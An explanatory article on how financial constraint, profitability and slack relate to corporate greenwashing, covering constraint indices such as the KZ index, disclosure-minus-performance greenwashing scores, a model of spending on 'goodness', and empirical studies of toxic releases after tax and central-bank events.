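# Financial constraints, profitability and greenwashing

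## What do financial constraint, slack and greenwashing mean, and how are they measured?

Greenwashing means making a firm's environmental record look better than it is through false, vague or selective statements. Such statements cost much less than cleaning up a factory. Researchers in finance and management have therefore asked whether firms that are short of money or perform badly make environmental claims instead of taking action, and whether firms with money to spare do act. The same question applies to AI developers that lose money and need a great deal of capital, though their claims are about safety rather than pollution.

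"Short of money" can mean several things, however, and two studies that pick different meanings can reach opposite answers without contradicting each other.

### Five conditions that people run together

A firm faces a *financial constraint* when it cannot raise, at a reasonable price, the money for everything it would otherwise choose to do. *Financial Constraints and Stock Returns* (Lamont, Polk and Saá-Requejo, 2001) uses the term for frictions that stop a firm from funding all the investments it wants, and explicitly excludes bankruptcy risk. *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?* (Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2013) defines the term without reference to profit, using a curve that shows the price a firm must pay for each additional unit of capital. If the price barely rises as the firm raises more, the firm is unconstrained. The steeper the curve, the more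 constrained the firm is, and where the curve is vertical, the firm cannot raise another dollar at any price.

An *unprofitable* firm is one whose costs exceed its revenue. The usual measure of profitability is return on assets (ROA), which is profit divided by total assets. An unprofitable firm isn't necessarily financially constrained. For example, a biotechnology company with nothing to sell yet might lose $50 million a year but always find buyers for new shares because investors expect its drug to work. A profitable firm can also be constrained, such as a family-owned foundry that earns a steady profit but has already pledged its buildings as security, and whose bank refuses a loan for a cleaner furnace.

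Both kinds of firm appear in the data. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist studied US listed firms from 1989 to 2011. Firms with no history of paying dividends were more likely to make losses than dividend payers, yet 9.3% of them raised equity from outside investors in a given year, compared with 4.3% of payers. Small private companies were more like the foundry. They did not borrow significantly more when a tax change made borrowing more worthwhile, even after the researchers excluded loss-making years.

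*Financial distress* means difficulty in paying existing debts, with bankruptcy a real possibility. Li, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Costly External Equity*, describe it as cash flow too small to cover current obligations. A constrained firm, by contrast, may pay every bill on time but be unable to fund a new investment, such as a second plant. In Li and colleagues' data on US firms, the correlations between measures of constraint and measures of distress ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 in absolute value, so the two conditions are only loosely related.

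An *indebted* firm has high leverage, the share of its financing that is debt. Leverage alone is a poor guide to financial constraint. A water utility with captive customers can carry heavy debts for decades and still borrow more, while a start-up may have no debt because no bank will lend to it.

*Slack* is money or borrowing capacity beyond what current operations need, which managers can use as they choose. The biotechnology company has access to capital but very little slack. It can raise money for a drug trial, but its investors would object if it spent the money on solar panels.

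Researchers rarely observe slack directly, so they use proxies. For example, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, use ROA, on the theory that profitable firms have discretionary money. But a firm can earn a good profit and have already committed all of it. Cash is also an ambiguous measure. *Defining current and expected financial constraints using AI* distinguishes firms that are constrained now, which have less cash and more debt, from firms that expect to be constrained later, which stockpile cash. A large cash balance may therefore be spare money, or managers may be holding it because they expect constraints.

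### Measuring constraint

Nobody can see a firm's supply curve of capital, so every measure of constraint is a guess from something visible. The best known goes back to the economists Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales, who in 1997 read the annual reports of 49 low-dividend manufacturers and judged, year by year, whether each could fund the investments it wanted. Lamont and colleagues then built a formula, the KZ index, from a regression that links those judgements to five accounting ratios. A higher score means a more constrained firm. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, whose study of social responsibility and constraint comes up later, print it in this form:

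KZ = −1.002 × CF/A − 39.368 × D/A − 1.315 × C/A + 3.139 × B + 0.283 × Q

CF is the year's cash flow, D is cash dividends and C is the cash the firm holds, each divided by A, its total assets at the start of the year. B is leverage, here total debt divided by debt plus the book value of equity. Q, or Tobin's Q, is roughly the market value of the firm divided by the book value of its assets, so a high Q means that investors expect growth. Here is the sum for two invented firms:

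| | Weight | Firm 1: ratio | Firm 1: adds | Firm 2: ratio | Firm 2: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −1.002 | 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.20 | +0.200 |
| Dividends | −39.368 | 0.02 | −0.787 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash | −1.315 | 0.20 | −0.263 | 0.05 | −0.066 |
| Leverage | 3.139 | 0.30 | +0.942 | 0.60 | +1.883 |
| Q | 0.283 | 1.5 | +0.425 | 3 | +0.849 |
| **KZ score** | | | **0.22** | | **2.87** |

Firm 2 scores as far more constrained, and most of its score comes from debt. Its losses add only 0.20. Dividends have a very large weight. If Firm 1 paid no dividend and nothing else changed, its score would rise from 0.22 to 1.00.

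A higher Q raises the score because a lack of money can hold a firm back only if it has good investment opportunities. But a high Q can also reflect a high share price, which lets a firm sell new shares on good terms and so makes it less constrained. Hong and colleagues see a further problem for research on corporate conduct, because some investors pay more for the shares of responsible companies, so the conduct being studied can itself affect the measure of constraint.

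Scores from different studies are also not comparable. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist use nearly the same weights but divide cash flow, dividends and cash by plant and equipment instead of by total assets. If plant and equipment made up half of Firm 1's assets, its score under their version would be about −0.93.

Partly for this reason, researchers mostly use the index to rank firms. By convention, they call the top third each year constrained and the bottom third unconstrained. This probably labels too many firms constrained. Kaplan and Zingales found signs of constraint in only 15% of their cases (a case is one firm in one year), which all came from low-dividend firms. The top third in Lamont and colleagues' study included 44 of the 49 cases that Kaplan and Zingales had judged at least possibly constrained, but also 206 of the 324 they had judged likely or certainly not constrained. So of the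 250 cases in the top third that Kaplan and Zingales had read about, they had judged fewer than one in five at least possibly constrained.

Hong and colleagues write that "no measure is perfect", and they use two others besides the index. The first is whether the firm bought back any of its own shares that year. A buyback gives money to shareholders, so a firm that makes one is presumably not desperate for capital, and a firm that makes none counts as constrained. This will mislabel many firms that simply had better uses for the money. The second is the average rating of the firm's bonds, converted to a number from 2 for the safest grade to 23 for default. Ratings come from analysts who study whether a firm can repay, but not all firms have rated bonds, and Hong and colleagues could match ratings to only about three quarters of their sample.

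Some researchers classify a firm as financially constrained if it pays no dividend or has no credit rating. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist point out that Microsoft would then count as constrained until it paid its first dividend in 2003, and Apple until just before its $17 billion bond issue in 2013.

Hadlock and Pierce (2010), in *New Evidence on Measuring Financial Constraints*, repeated the reading exercise on a random sample of firms and came away with serious doubts about the KZ index. They found size and age more useful, and proposed an index of their own:

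−0.737 × size + 0.043 × size² − 0.040 × age

Size is the logarithm of the firm's assets, capped at $4.5 billion, and age is its years on the stock market, capped at 37. Small, young firms score as constrained. The Whited-Wu index uses six variables, including cash flow, debt and sales growth, but in practice it is also close to a measure of size. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.94 between it and total assets, compared with −0.07 for the KZ index. Studies that use different indices can therefore classify almost unrelated groups of firms as constrained.

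A firm's size and age change slowly, so measures of financial constraint based on them can miss sudden trouble. In *Using 10-K Text to Gauge Financial Constraints*, Bodnaruk, Loughran and McDonald (2015) give the example of the New York Times Company, which in June 2008 was old, had $3.5 billion in assets and scored as unconstrained on some of the standard indices. Within twelve months it had eliminated its dividend and its share price had fallen 63%. They argue that the wording of its February 2008 annual report contained a warning. They count how often a report uses any of 184 words such as "required", "obligations" and "comply", and the proportion of these words in the company's report put it in the top 1.5% of all firms that year.

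According to Bodnaruk and colleagues, Hoberg and Maksimovic search more narrowly, for words like "delay" or "postpone" near words about investment. *Reading between the lines*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, describes a language model trained on 23,687 hand-labelled passages. *Uncovering Financial Constraints* (Linn and Weagley, 2023) uses a machine-learning model to find patterns in financial figures alone, so it can classify firms that the text measures leave out.

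Text-based measures depend on what managers choose to write, and managers write some of it to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bodnaruk and colleagues also concede that their tests do not directly identify healthy firms that grow more slowly than they would like because capital is expensive, even though such firms fit the definition of constraint.

### Do the measures work?

Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist tested five of the measures: no dividend, no credit rating, the KZ index, the Whited-Wu index and the index of size and age. Interest payments reduce a US firm's tax bill, so when a state raises its corporate tax, profitable firms there have more reason to borrow. They will borrow more unless they are constrained and can't.

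On all five measures, the listed firms classed as constrained increased their long-term debt by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points of assets relative to similar firms in neighbouring states, and the firms classed as unconstrained did not respond more strongly. The "constrained" firms also maintained their borrowing when taxes on banks reduced the supply of local loans. They paid out to shareholders part of the money they raised by selling shares, which firms short of capital would be unlikely to do. The later published version, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016), relies on the corporate tax and payout tests and reaches the same conclusion.

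Four of the five measures seem to pick out young, small, fast-growing firms. The fifth, the KZ index, instead picks out firms with more debt and less cash. The test on corporate taxes leaves out years in which a firm made a loss, because a firm without profits has no tax to save.

One group of listed firms, those with bond ratings below investment grade ("junk"), did behave as if constrained. This supports Hong and colleagues' measure, which uses how good a firm's rating is rather than whether it has one. But as they note, a low rating is also a sign of too much debt and approaching distress, so the measure that holds up best mixes constraint with distress. When a study reports that constrained firms behave worse, it is worth checking which measure it used and whether the result holds with a different kind of measure.

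### Measuring greenwashing

Research on greenwashing distinguishes between symbolic and substantive action. *Symbolic action* is a pledge, policy or report that costs little and leaves operations unchanged, such as announcing a net-zero target. *Substantive action* is a costly change in operations that alters the firm's effect on the environment, such as replacing a coal boiler. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a review of research on environmental management, groups existing definitions by whether they consider a firm's intent, effort or results. The same action can be classified differently under each. For example, a firm may sincerely overhaul a plant without reducing its emissions, which would count as substantive by intent and effort but not by results. *Demand-driven corporate social responsibility*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that substantive action is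 relatively rare and reduces short-term profit margins.

Symbolic action is greenwashing only if it misleads. A firm that publishes a target and says plainly that it has not yet acted on it misleads nobody. Researchers try to measure the gap between how green a firm appears and how green it is, commonly by subtracting one from the other.

Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki measure greenwashing at 200 large European firms as the gap between disclosure and performance. For disclosure, they use a firm's grade from CDP, an organisation that collects climate questionnaires from companies, and convert it to a number from 8 for an A down to 0 for an F. For performance, they use greenhouse gas emissions divided by revenue. They standardise both measures, because the units differ, by subtracting the sector average and dividing by the standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. They then reverse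 the sign on emissions so that higher means cleaner, and subtract standardised performance from standardised disclosure to get the score.

Suppose the average grade in a sector is 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and average emissions are 400 tonnes per million euros of revenue, with a standard deviation of 200. A firm with an A-minus, worth 7, scores (7 − 5)/2 = +1 on disclosure. If it emits 600 tonnes per million euros, it scores −1 on performance. Its overall score is 1 − (−1) = +2, which counts as greenwashing. A firm with a C-minus, worth 3, that emits 200 tonnes per million euros scores −1 on disclosure and +1 on performance, so its overall score is −1 − 1 = −2. A negative overall score counts as *brownwashing*, making a firm's environmental record look worse than it is, usually to reassure shareholders about costs.

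A score of zero does not mean that a firm is clean. A heavy polluter with a poor grade scores zero because its disclosure matches its performance. And since every sector averages zero by construction, a sector in which all firms exaggerate to the same degree would show no greenwashing. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) describes greenhushing, in which firms deliberately say nothing about their environmental impact. A clean firm that ignores the CDP questionnaire gets an F, and its negative score classes it as a brownwasher, although it never claimed to be worse than it is.

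The choice of rating also affects the results. When Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced the CDP grade with an environmental score from the data company LSEG for the same firms, the strongest predictor of a wide gap no longer predicted one.

The alternative is to check a firm's claims against official records. If a company's report claims full compliance with environmental law but the regulator's register shows a fine for dumping waste that year, the claim is false. Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 works on automated detection and found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases, so they want researchers to build on such judgements from regulators, courts and investigative journalists. Most of the works had tested their methods on substitutes such as vague wording or an upbeat tone.

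Official records have the opposite weakness to the subtraction score. They are reliable, but they cover only firms that someone investigated. A firm whose statements are misleading but legal never appears in them. When the Australian consumer regulator reviewed the environmental claims of 247 businesses in 2022, it flagged 57% of the businesses, a higher share than a count of court cases would suggest. A firm in a region with few inspectors will have a clean record whatever it does, so a study that relies on these records may partly be measuring how hard the inspectors work.

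## Why might a shortage of money push a firm towards talk?

Cleaning up costs money, so a firm short of money may not do it. That explains why the firm fails to act, but not why it would talk instead. The talk needs a separate argument, which economists have worked out in less detail.

### Why a constrained firm stops acting

Hong and colleagues model a firm that has a limited amount of funds, which they write as Γ (the Greek capital gamma). The firm can spend these funds on productive capital, K, such as machines and buildings, or on what they call "goodness", G, which includes cleaner technology, community programmes and charity. A unit of either costs 1, so the firm faces the limit

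K + G ≤ Γ

A low Γ stands for a firm that has little cash and finds it hard to borrow. Capital produces output, and each additional unit adds less than the one before. Profit is output minus capital, K, and spending on goodness, G. Whoever runs the firm wants both profit and goodness, and Hong and colleagues leave open why they want goodness. Shareholders may like the firm to give on their behalf, managers may enjoy the praise, or customers may reward it. The main predictions are the same in each case.

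Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that K units of capital produce output worth 20√K, and that G units of goodness bring a benefit worth 20 ln(1 + G/10), where ln is the natural logarithm. The next unit of capital then adds about 10/√K to output, and the next unit of goodness adds about 20/(10 + G) in benefit. Three firms that differ only in their funds would make these choices:

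| Funds Γ | Capital K | Goodness G | Profit | Net value of one more unit of funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 69.4 | 1.24 |
| 60 | 55.1 | 4.9 | 88.5 | 0.35 |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 90.0 | 0 |

The firm with 110 is unconstrained. It buys capital until the next unit would add exactly what it costs, at K = 100, and buys goodness by the same rule until G = 10. If it had 200, it would buy the same amounts and leave the rest unspent.

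The firm with 60 can't afford all of that, so it splits its money between capital and goodness so that one more unit of either would add the same value. At K = 55.1 and G = 4.9, that value is about 1.35. Since a unit costs 1, one more unit of funds would give this firm a net gain of about 0.35.

The firm with 20 spends nothing on goodness. Even after it has put all 20 units into capital, another unit of capital would add 2.24, while the first unit of goodness would add only 2. In this example, a firm starts to spend on goodness only when its funds pass 25, because at K = 25 the next unit of capital also adds exactly 2. Hong and colleagues prove that such a cut-off, Γ*, always exists under their assumptions. It exists because the first units of capital are enormously valuable, while the benefit from the first unit of goodness is limited. A bakery, for example, would buy an oven before solar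 panels because it can't earn anything without the oven.

Hong and colleagues rule out negative goodness, but they note that a constrained firm would be tempted by it. Without that restriction, the firm with 20 would choose a G of about −0.9. In a real factory, that might mean leaving a worn-out filter in place to free up money for production.

This leads to two predictions: less constrained firms spend more on goodness, and when money becomes easier to get, constrained firms increase their goodness by more than unconstrained firms do. The second prediction has an exception for firms with very little money. If a firm's funds rise from 60 to 70, its goodness rises from 4.9 to 6, but if they rise from 10 to 20, its goodness stays at zero. Such a firm may therefore respond to new money no more than a rich one does.

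The profit column matters for any study that compares profitable firms with unprofitable ones. Even if goodness earns the firm nothing and only pleases its managers, profit and goodness rise together from Γ = 25 until Γ reaches 89, because more funds allow a firm to increase both. Someone who compared these firms could easily conclude that good conduct raises profit. Hong and colleagues raise this objection to much of the research that reports such a link.

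### Why it might start talking

This model does not include talk. A firm chooses only how to spend its money, and what it tells people does not affect how much it has.

A researcher who measured greenwashing by subtracting performance from disclosure could find more of it among constrained firms even if those firms made no new claims. If all firms publish the same glossy report every year and the constrained ones cut their spending on pollution control, the gap between disclosure and performance widens for the constrained firms. To show that a firm *replaces* action with talk, a researcher has to show that its claims grew, or at least that it had a reason to make them that richer firms lacked.

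A constrained firm would have such a reason if a claim attracted money. Suppose that a firm in the example above can make an environmental claim that costs almost nothing, and that investors who believe it supply 10 more units of funds. Hong and colleagues do not include this possibility. Those 10 units are worth 10.2 to the firm with 20, 3.0 to the firm with 60, and nothing to the firm with 110, so the most constrained firm has by far the most to gain. That firm would put about 9.2 of the 10 units into capital and only 0.8 into goodness, so most of the money from investors who thought they were paying for a greener firm would go towards making it bigger.

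This argument holds only if the green claim brings in money. If the claim mainly pleases customers or holds off a regulator, a rich firm may want to make it just as much. And if investors see green spending as a waste, a claim could discourage them from investing, which would give an unprofitable firm a reason to stay silent.

In *Talk or Walk the Talk?*, Chen (2023) builds a fuller model with investors who care about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and finds that firms with poor business performance are particularly likely to greenwash and to benefit from it. When managers can easily manipulate their disclosures, a stronger investor preference for green companies can reduce green investment, because more firms greenwash, investors trust disclosures less, and they pay less for all green claims, including those of honest firms. Poor performance isn't the same as financial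 constraint, though, so Chen's result supports the illustration only for firms that have both problems.

### Why would investors believe it?

*Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) studies a firm that wants a high share price and knows how sustainable it is. Investors know that the firm can make a claim about its sustainability at no cost and that nobody can verify it. Some investors care only about financial returns. Others want more of the firm's shares, but only if they think it is sustainable enough after hearing the claim. If every firm makes the same claim, it gives these investors no reason to change their minds.

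In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used the job market to explain when a signal carries information. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki apply his condition to green claims. A claim informs investors only if weak firms find it too costly to copy. Any firm can publish a sentence about its commitment to the planet, but to retrofit a plant or close a coal boiler it must spend money it can't get back, and outsiders can check that the work happened.

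A shortage of money makes this condition harder to meet. In the example, a penalty worth 4 would deter a dirty firm with funds of 60 from making a false claim, because the claim would gain it only 3.0. The same penalty would not deter a dirty firm with funds of 20, which would gain 10.2. A rule strict enough to deter well-funded firms may therefore fail to deter constrained ones.

Costly signals have a different problem, because they partly sort firms by how much money they have. Suppose investors will believe only a firm that has already spent 5 units on clean equipment. The firm with 110 spends 10 on goodness anyway, so it passes without changing anything. The firm with 20 would have to cut its capital from 20 to 15, and its output would fall from 89.4 to 77.5. A constrained firm that sincerely wants to be clean may have only words to offer, and investors cannot distinguish those words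 from a dishonest firm's.

In practice, many green signals are cheap to copy. Bowen (2014) reviews research on when firms adopt green practices only for show in *Perspectives on symbolic corporate environmentalism*. She finds that this is more likely where outsiders can see little, monitoring is weak and penalties are low. One of her examples is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Firms choose and pay their own auditors, and the audits are fairly short and rely mostly on documents the firm provides.

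Bowen also warns that a gap between image and reality can be unintentional, for instance when senior managers announce a plan that the rest of the company never carries out. Running out of money could cause the same gap. A firm that announces a new furnace in a good year and loses its loan the next will look like a greenwasher, even though its managers meant what they said.

### What does a firm do with spare money?

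If a shortage of money stops action, spare money should encourage it, an idea known as slack resources theory. The management scholar L. J. Bourgeois wrote in 1981 that slack lets an organisation adapt to pressure or change its strategy (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets*). In *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, Waddock and Graves (1997) apply this to responsible conduct, arguing that a firm that has done well financially can invest some of the money left over in its community, its employees or the environment. A firm in financial trouble has little money for anything optional.

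Waddock and Graves also offer an explanation in which the cause runs the other way. Under what they call good management theory, treating employees and neighbours well raises profits. They think both explanations could be true at once.

Waddock and Graves also consider whether the good conduct of profitable firms might be partly "posturing". Managers who don't care much about social goals may still do just enough to avoid bad publicity. Waddock and Graves doubt that this explains their own results, because their ratings cover many kinds of behaviour and draw on sources outside the firm. They add that posturing can become sincere, as when a firm sets up a programme for show and ends up with staff who take it seriously.

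Bowen (2002), in *Organizational slack and corporate greening*, presents the strongest challenge to the slack resources theory. She agrees that managers can use spare resources to experiment with green products and technology, but argues that they can also use them to build buffers against pressure for change, such as a large environmental department or a lobbying operation, while the core of the business carries on as before. On this argument, rich firms can afford such elaborate symbolic action and constrained firms can't.

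Bowen drew her examples from 35 interviews in British public companies. Her doctoral thesis, *Does size matter?* (Bowen, 2001), describes similar interviews in more detail, and the cases are mixed. A commercially successful manufacturer described joining other companies to clean up a lake as a kind of hobby, which cost a couple of hundred thousand pounds and made people feel good. It saved its larger projects for when it had to secure its supplies or when customers would pay. A manager at a very profitable utility complained that the company had never looked for a radically better way to treat sewage because it had never felt any need to. Both companies had money to spare, but neither used it as the slack resources theory would suggest.

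A retailer that had lost money in seven of the previous eight years fits the theory better. Its manager was sure the directors would refuse to spend £50,000 on certifying a forest, while its main competitor was thought to have spent around £2 million on such work. But the retailer is also one of Bowen's examples of lobbying, because it took part in lobbying over new environmental laws to avoid rules it disliked. So a firm doesn't need to be rich to lobby. Lobbying may take only some of a manager's time, and a firm that can't afford to comply with a new rule has a strong reason to oppose it.

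Talk isn't always cheaper than action. At one site of a struggling chemicals company, an employee spent 80% of his time dealing with complaints. The company was investing in the boilers to try to stop the complaints for good, which Bowen interprets as an attempt to free his time for the business. She argues more generally that when slack is low, managers search hardest for environmental measures that also cut costs, such as using less energy or packaging. In Hong and colleagues' model, such spending would count as productive capital, so even a very constrained firm might do it. Their prediction of zero goodness applies to measures that don't pay for themselves.

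The type of slack may matter too. Symeou, Zyglidopoulos and Gardberg (2019), in *Corporate environmental performance*, report that uncommitted resources are associated with better environmental performance, and resources already tied up in operations with worse performance. This is a reason for caution about tests that treat slack as a single thing.

### Lenders, failure and reputation

A constrained firm often depends on a few lenders, who may watch it closely. A bank that has lent against a factory has reason to care whether the land is contaminated, and it can demand documents that ordinary shareholders never see. If it catches the firm in a false claim, it can charge more or refuse to renew the loan. *The High Cost of Looking Green*, from the Smith School of Business, reports research showing that lenders treat greenwashing as a risk and factor it into the price of loans.

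The invented example shows why the form of the penalty could matter a great deal. Suppose a believed claim brings in 10 units, but discovery makes lenders withdraw 10 of the units the firm already had. The firm with 20 gains 10.2 if it succeeds and loses 16.2 if it fails, so it should stay honest whenever the chance of discovery is above about 39%. The firm with 60 gains 3.0 or loses 4.0, and its threshold is about 42%. The most constrained firm is slightly more cautious than the comfortable one, because its shortage makes new money more valuable but also makes losing existing money more damaging. A fixed fine leaves the constrained firm much more tempted to lie than the comfortable one, while a threat to its funding can remove that difference.

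This argument requires lenders to look at environmental claims, but many may consider only whether the firm will repay. They might even welcome cuts to environmental spending that leave more cash for interest payments. *Financial Market Structure for ESG Integration* (2024) adds that most ESG claims are hard to verify without binding accounting standards. In its model, competition between lenders also prevents green lenders from keeping unsuitable borrowers out of the market. A borrower that a careful bank turns away can often go to a less careful one.

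A firm near bankruptcy has more reason to make a false claim, because it may collapse before it is fined. Suppose the firm with 60 would gain 3.0 from a false claim now but face a certain fine of 4 in three years. It stays honest. If it has an even chance of collapsing before the fine arrives, the expected fine drops to 2 and the claim becomes worthwhile, as long as the benefit comes before the collapse. This argument applies to firms in financial distress. A healthy young firm that can't raise money for a second plant still expects to be around when the fine comes, so it has no such reason to ignore it.

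A rich, well-known firm also has a reputation to protect, which could affect its claims. Outsiders pay more attention to it, so it faces more pressure to announce something. In her thesis, Bowen pooled 21 earlier studies and found that larger organisations had somewhat more ambitious environmental strategies (a correlation of 0.28) but were no more likely to put environmental measures into practice (−0.01). Size is only a rough stand-in for wealth or fame, but this pattern is consistent with attention producing declarations more readily than action.

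On the other hand, a firm with a good name loses more than an obscure one if someone exposes its greenwashing. Firms can gain social approval from symbolic action and lose it when the gap between symbol and substance becomes public, which Bowen describes as a central tension in the research. A famous firm might therefore make many claims but word them carefully, with distant targets and few statements that a journalist could prove false.

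### What each argument predicts

These arguments disagree about which firms should talk without acting, and also about what should happen when a firm's finances improve.

| Argument | Where empty talk should be most common | What should happen when money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint stops action (Hong and colleagues) | No prediction about talk, but the most constrained firms act least | Action rises, except at firms that remain below the cut-off |
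| Claims attract funds | The most constrained firms, especially just before they raise money | Claims become less frequent |
| Slack pays for action | No prediction about talk, but firms with the least slack act least | Action rises |
| Slack pays for buffers | Firms with the most spare money | Lobbying and environmental departments grow, while operations stay the same |
| Lenders watch closely | Constrained firms with few loans | Firms that pay off their loans make looser claims |
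| Failure makes penalties irrelevant | Firms close to bankruptcy | False claims fall once survival is likely |
| Reputation needs protection | Famous firms for vague claims, obscure firms for plainly false ones | Little changes, because fame changes slowly |

Debt makes some of these predictions hard to separate. Firms with heavy debts score high on the KZ index, and they are likely both to have lenders watching them and to be closer to bankruptcy. Monitoring by lenders should reduce false claims, while the risk of bankruptcy should increase them. A study may therefore find no link between the KZ index and greenwashing because the two effects cancel out.

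## Do firms short of money spend less on pollution control and safety?

Mostly they do. In nearly all the research on toxic releases, spills, carbon emissions and workplace injuries, firms with less money have worse records. Few researchers could see how much a firm spent, though. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety. Most researchers therefore measure results, such as the number of employees injured, and infer the spending from them.

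A link between money and pollution can also arise for other reasons. Bad management may cause a factory to both lose money and leak pollutants. Pollution may also cause the shortage of money, since a large spill is expensive. Researchers therefore look for a *quasi-natural experiment*, an outside event, such as a tax change, that altered some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to their environmental conduct. They then compare changes at the affected firms with changes at similar, unaffected firms.

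Suppose a tax cut gives cash to one group of firms, and their spills fall from 100 a year to 90. Over the same period, spills at similar firms that got no cash rise from 100 to 105. The estimated effect of the cash is 15 fewer spills a year, assuming that spills at the first group would also have risen to 105 without it.

### Ratings of large US companies

Hong and colleagues predicted that less constrained firms spend more on "goodness", and tested this on large US listed firms in the S&P 500 index from 1991 to 2008. They measured goodness with ratings from KLD, a firm that assessed companies' social responsibility. KLD listed each company's strengths and concerns in six areas: community, diversity, employees, environment, products and governance. For example, a strong pollution prevention programme counted as a strength and a breach of the Clean Air Act as a concern. Hong and colleagues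 scored each company by subtracting its number of concerns from its number of strengths. The average score was about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

Less constrained firms scored higher on all three of the measures of constraint that Hong and colleagues used:

| Measure of constraint | Comparison | Difference in score | As a share of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZ index | A firm one standard deviation less constrained | +0.16 | 7% |
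| Share buybacks | A firm that bought back shares, against one that didn't | +0.23 | 10% |
| Bond rating | A firm with a rating one standard deviation better | +0.45 | 19% |

These differences are small. The largest comes from bond ratings, which mix constraint with distress.

Hong and colleagues used the internet share boom of 1996 to 2000 to test for cause. Investors paid high prices even for shares in firms outside technology, so firms that had struggled to raise money could sell new shares on good terms. Hong and colleagues left out technology firms, sorted the rest by how financially constrained they had been in 1991 and 1992, and checked whether the constrained ones caught up during the boom.

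Constrained firms' scores improved relative to those of other firms during the boom. Over the whole period, each extra point on the KZ index was associated with a score 0.13 lower, but during the boom this relationship shifted by 0.165 in the opposite direction, enough to cancel it. Hong and colleagues found similar estimates whether they compared the boom with the years before or the years after, so a steady upward trend among constrained firms is an unlikely explanation. However, none of the estimates that use the later years is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that constrained firms improved during the boom is stronger than the evidence that they slipped back afterwards.

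Constrained firms' spending on plant and equipment hardly responded to the boom. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that responsible conduct isn't core to these businesses.

However, their outcome is a rating, and only one of its six parts concerns the environment. When they analysed the parts separately, the results were less precise, though the environmental part moved in the expected direction. A rater may also give a point for a pollution prevention programme that exists mainly on paper.

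### Toxic releases from factories

*Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) measures pollution itself. US factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Xu and Kim used the figures for 1990 to 2014 and identified financially constrained firms from the wording of their annual reports. Constrained firms released more of these chemicals than other firms did. Xu and Kim then examined three kinds of event that made it easier for firms to get money.

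The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 created a tax holiday that let US companies bring home profits from their foreign subsidiaries at a one-time tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. This gave firms with profits abroad cheaper access to cash but did nothing for purely domestic firms. The act had nothing to do with pollution, so if the firms with foreign profits then cut their releases more than other firms did, the cash is a likely reason.

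Another test used a rise in property prices. When prices go up in a city, a firm that owns land there can offer lenders more collateral and so borrow more, without changing its business. This test isolates the effect of financing less well than the tax holiday does, because a local boom may also affect a firm's sales.

The third involved mutual funds. When savers put a lot of money into a fund, the fund buys more shares in the companies it holds, which temporarily raises their prices. Those companies can then sell new shares on better terms. The savers probably knew nothing about the factories of any one company in the fund.

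Toxic releases fell after all three kinds of event, by 8% to 18%, with an average of about 14%. Xu and Kim also estimate that constrained firms cut their spending on pollution control by 14%, or $7.14 million a year for an average firm. This is one of the few estimates of spending itself. Such cuts are tempting because the cheapest way to get rid of a toxic by-product is usually to release it. In Xu and Kim's figures, plants released 65% of the toxic waste they generated straight into the environment.

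They use an EPA report on the Clean Air Act to estimate the harm. The report implies that each dollar cut from pollution control costs society $60, so $7.14 million in cuts would cost $428 million. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that every dollar of pollution control does the same amount of good. Their total of about $8 billion for all firms over the whole period is also hard to reconcile with the $428 million figure, because 19 average firms would reach that total in a single year.

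Financial constraints had less effect where regulators were strict. In areas that fail national air quality standards, the EPA monitors polluters more closely and penalties are heavier. Xu and Kim found that constrained firms moved money towards plants in these areas and cut pollution control in areas with looser rules. Small polluters, which get less attention from the EPA, also responded to constraints much more than large ones.

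### The Federal Reserve's bond programme

Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, used a different event. In September 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it would buy $400 billion of government bonds with 6 to 30 years left to run, and sell the same value of bonds with three years or less left. This left fewer long-term government bonds on the market, so companies could fill the gap with their own long-term bonds and pay less interest than before. Firms that already relied on long-term debt gained most. Goetz measured this reliance from each firm's accounts before 2007, so the programme could not have influenced it.

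He first looked at the environmental scores the data company Thomson Reuters gave 1,306 US firms. Firms that relied more on long-term debt improved their scores slightly after 2011. A firm one standard deviation more reliant on such debt gained about 1 point, when the average score was 53. These firms' social and governance scores did not improve.

Goetz then used the Toxics Release Inventory, matching 9,978 plants to 910 parent companies. These plants produce about half of all reported toxic releases in the United States. After the programme began, emissions fell more at plants whose parent relied heavily on long-term debt, and those plants were more likely to adopt measures to reduce pollution. Cheap borrowing could easily have raised emissions instead, because a firm may use the money to expand, and a bigger factory with the same equipment pollutes more.

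Factories report their own releases, so a fall in the figures could just mean that they underreported more. Goetz checked the figures against readings from EPA stations that measure air pollution directly. These also showed pollution falling more in areas where the plants' parent companies relied more on long-term debt.

Goetz's argument is weakest on whether the programme made it easier for companies to borrow. Economists disagree about how much it lowered companies' borrowing costs, and some research he cites found little effect on corporate bonds overall. He relies on other work, which found that firms dependent on long-term debt sold more bonds and expanded after the programme was announced.

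Goetz also found that companies added new pollution control mainly at plants where penalties were likely, either because the plant had already broken the rules or because local air quality was getting worse. They favoured these plants over others they owned. This does not fit easily with Xu and Kim's results, because if constrained firms protect their closely watched plants and neglect the rest, they should spend new money mostly on the neglected ones.

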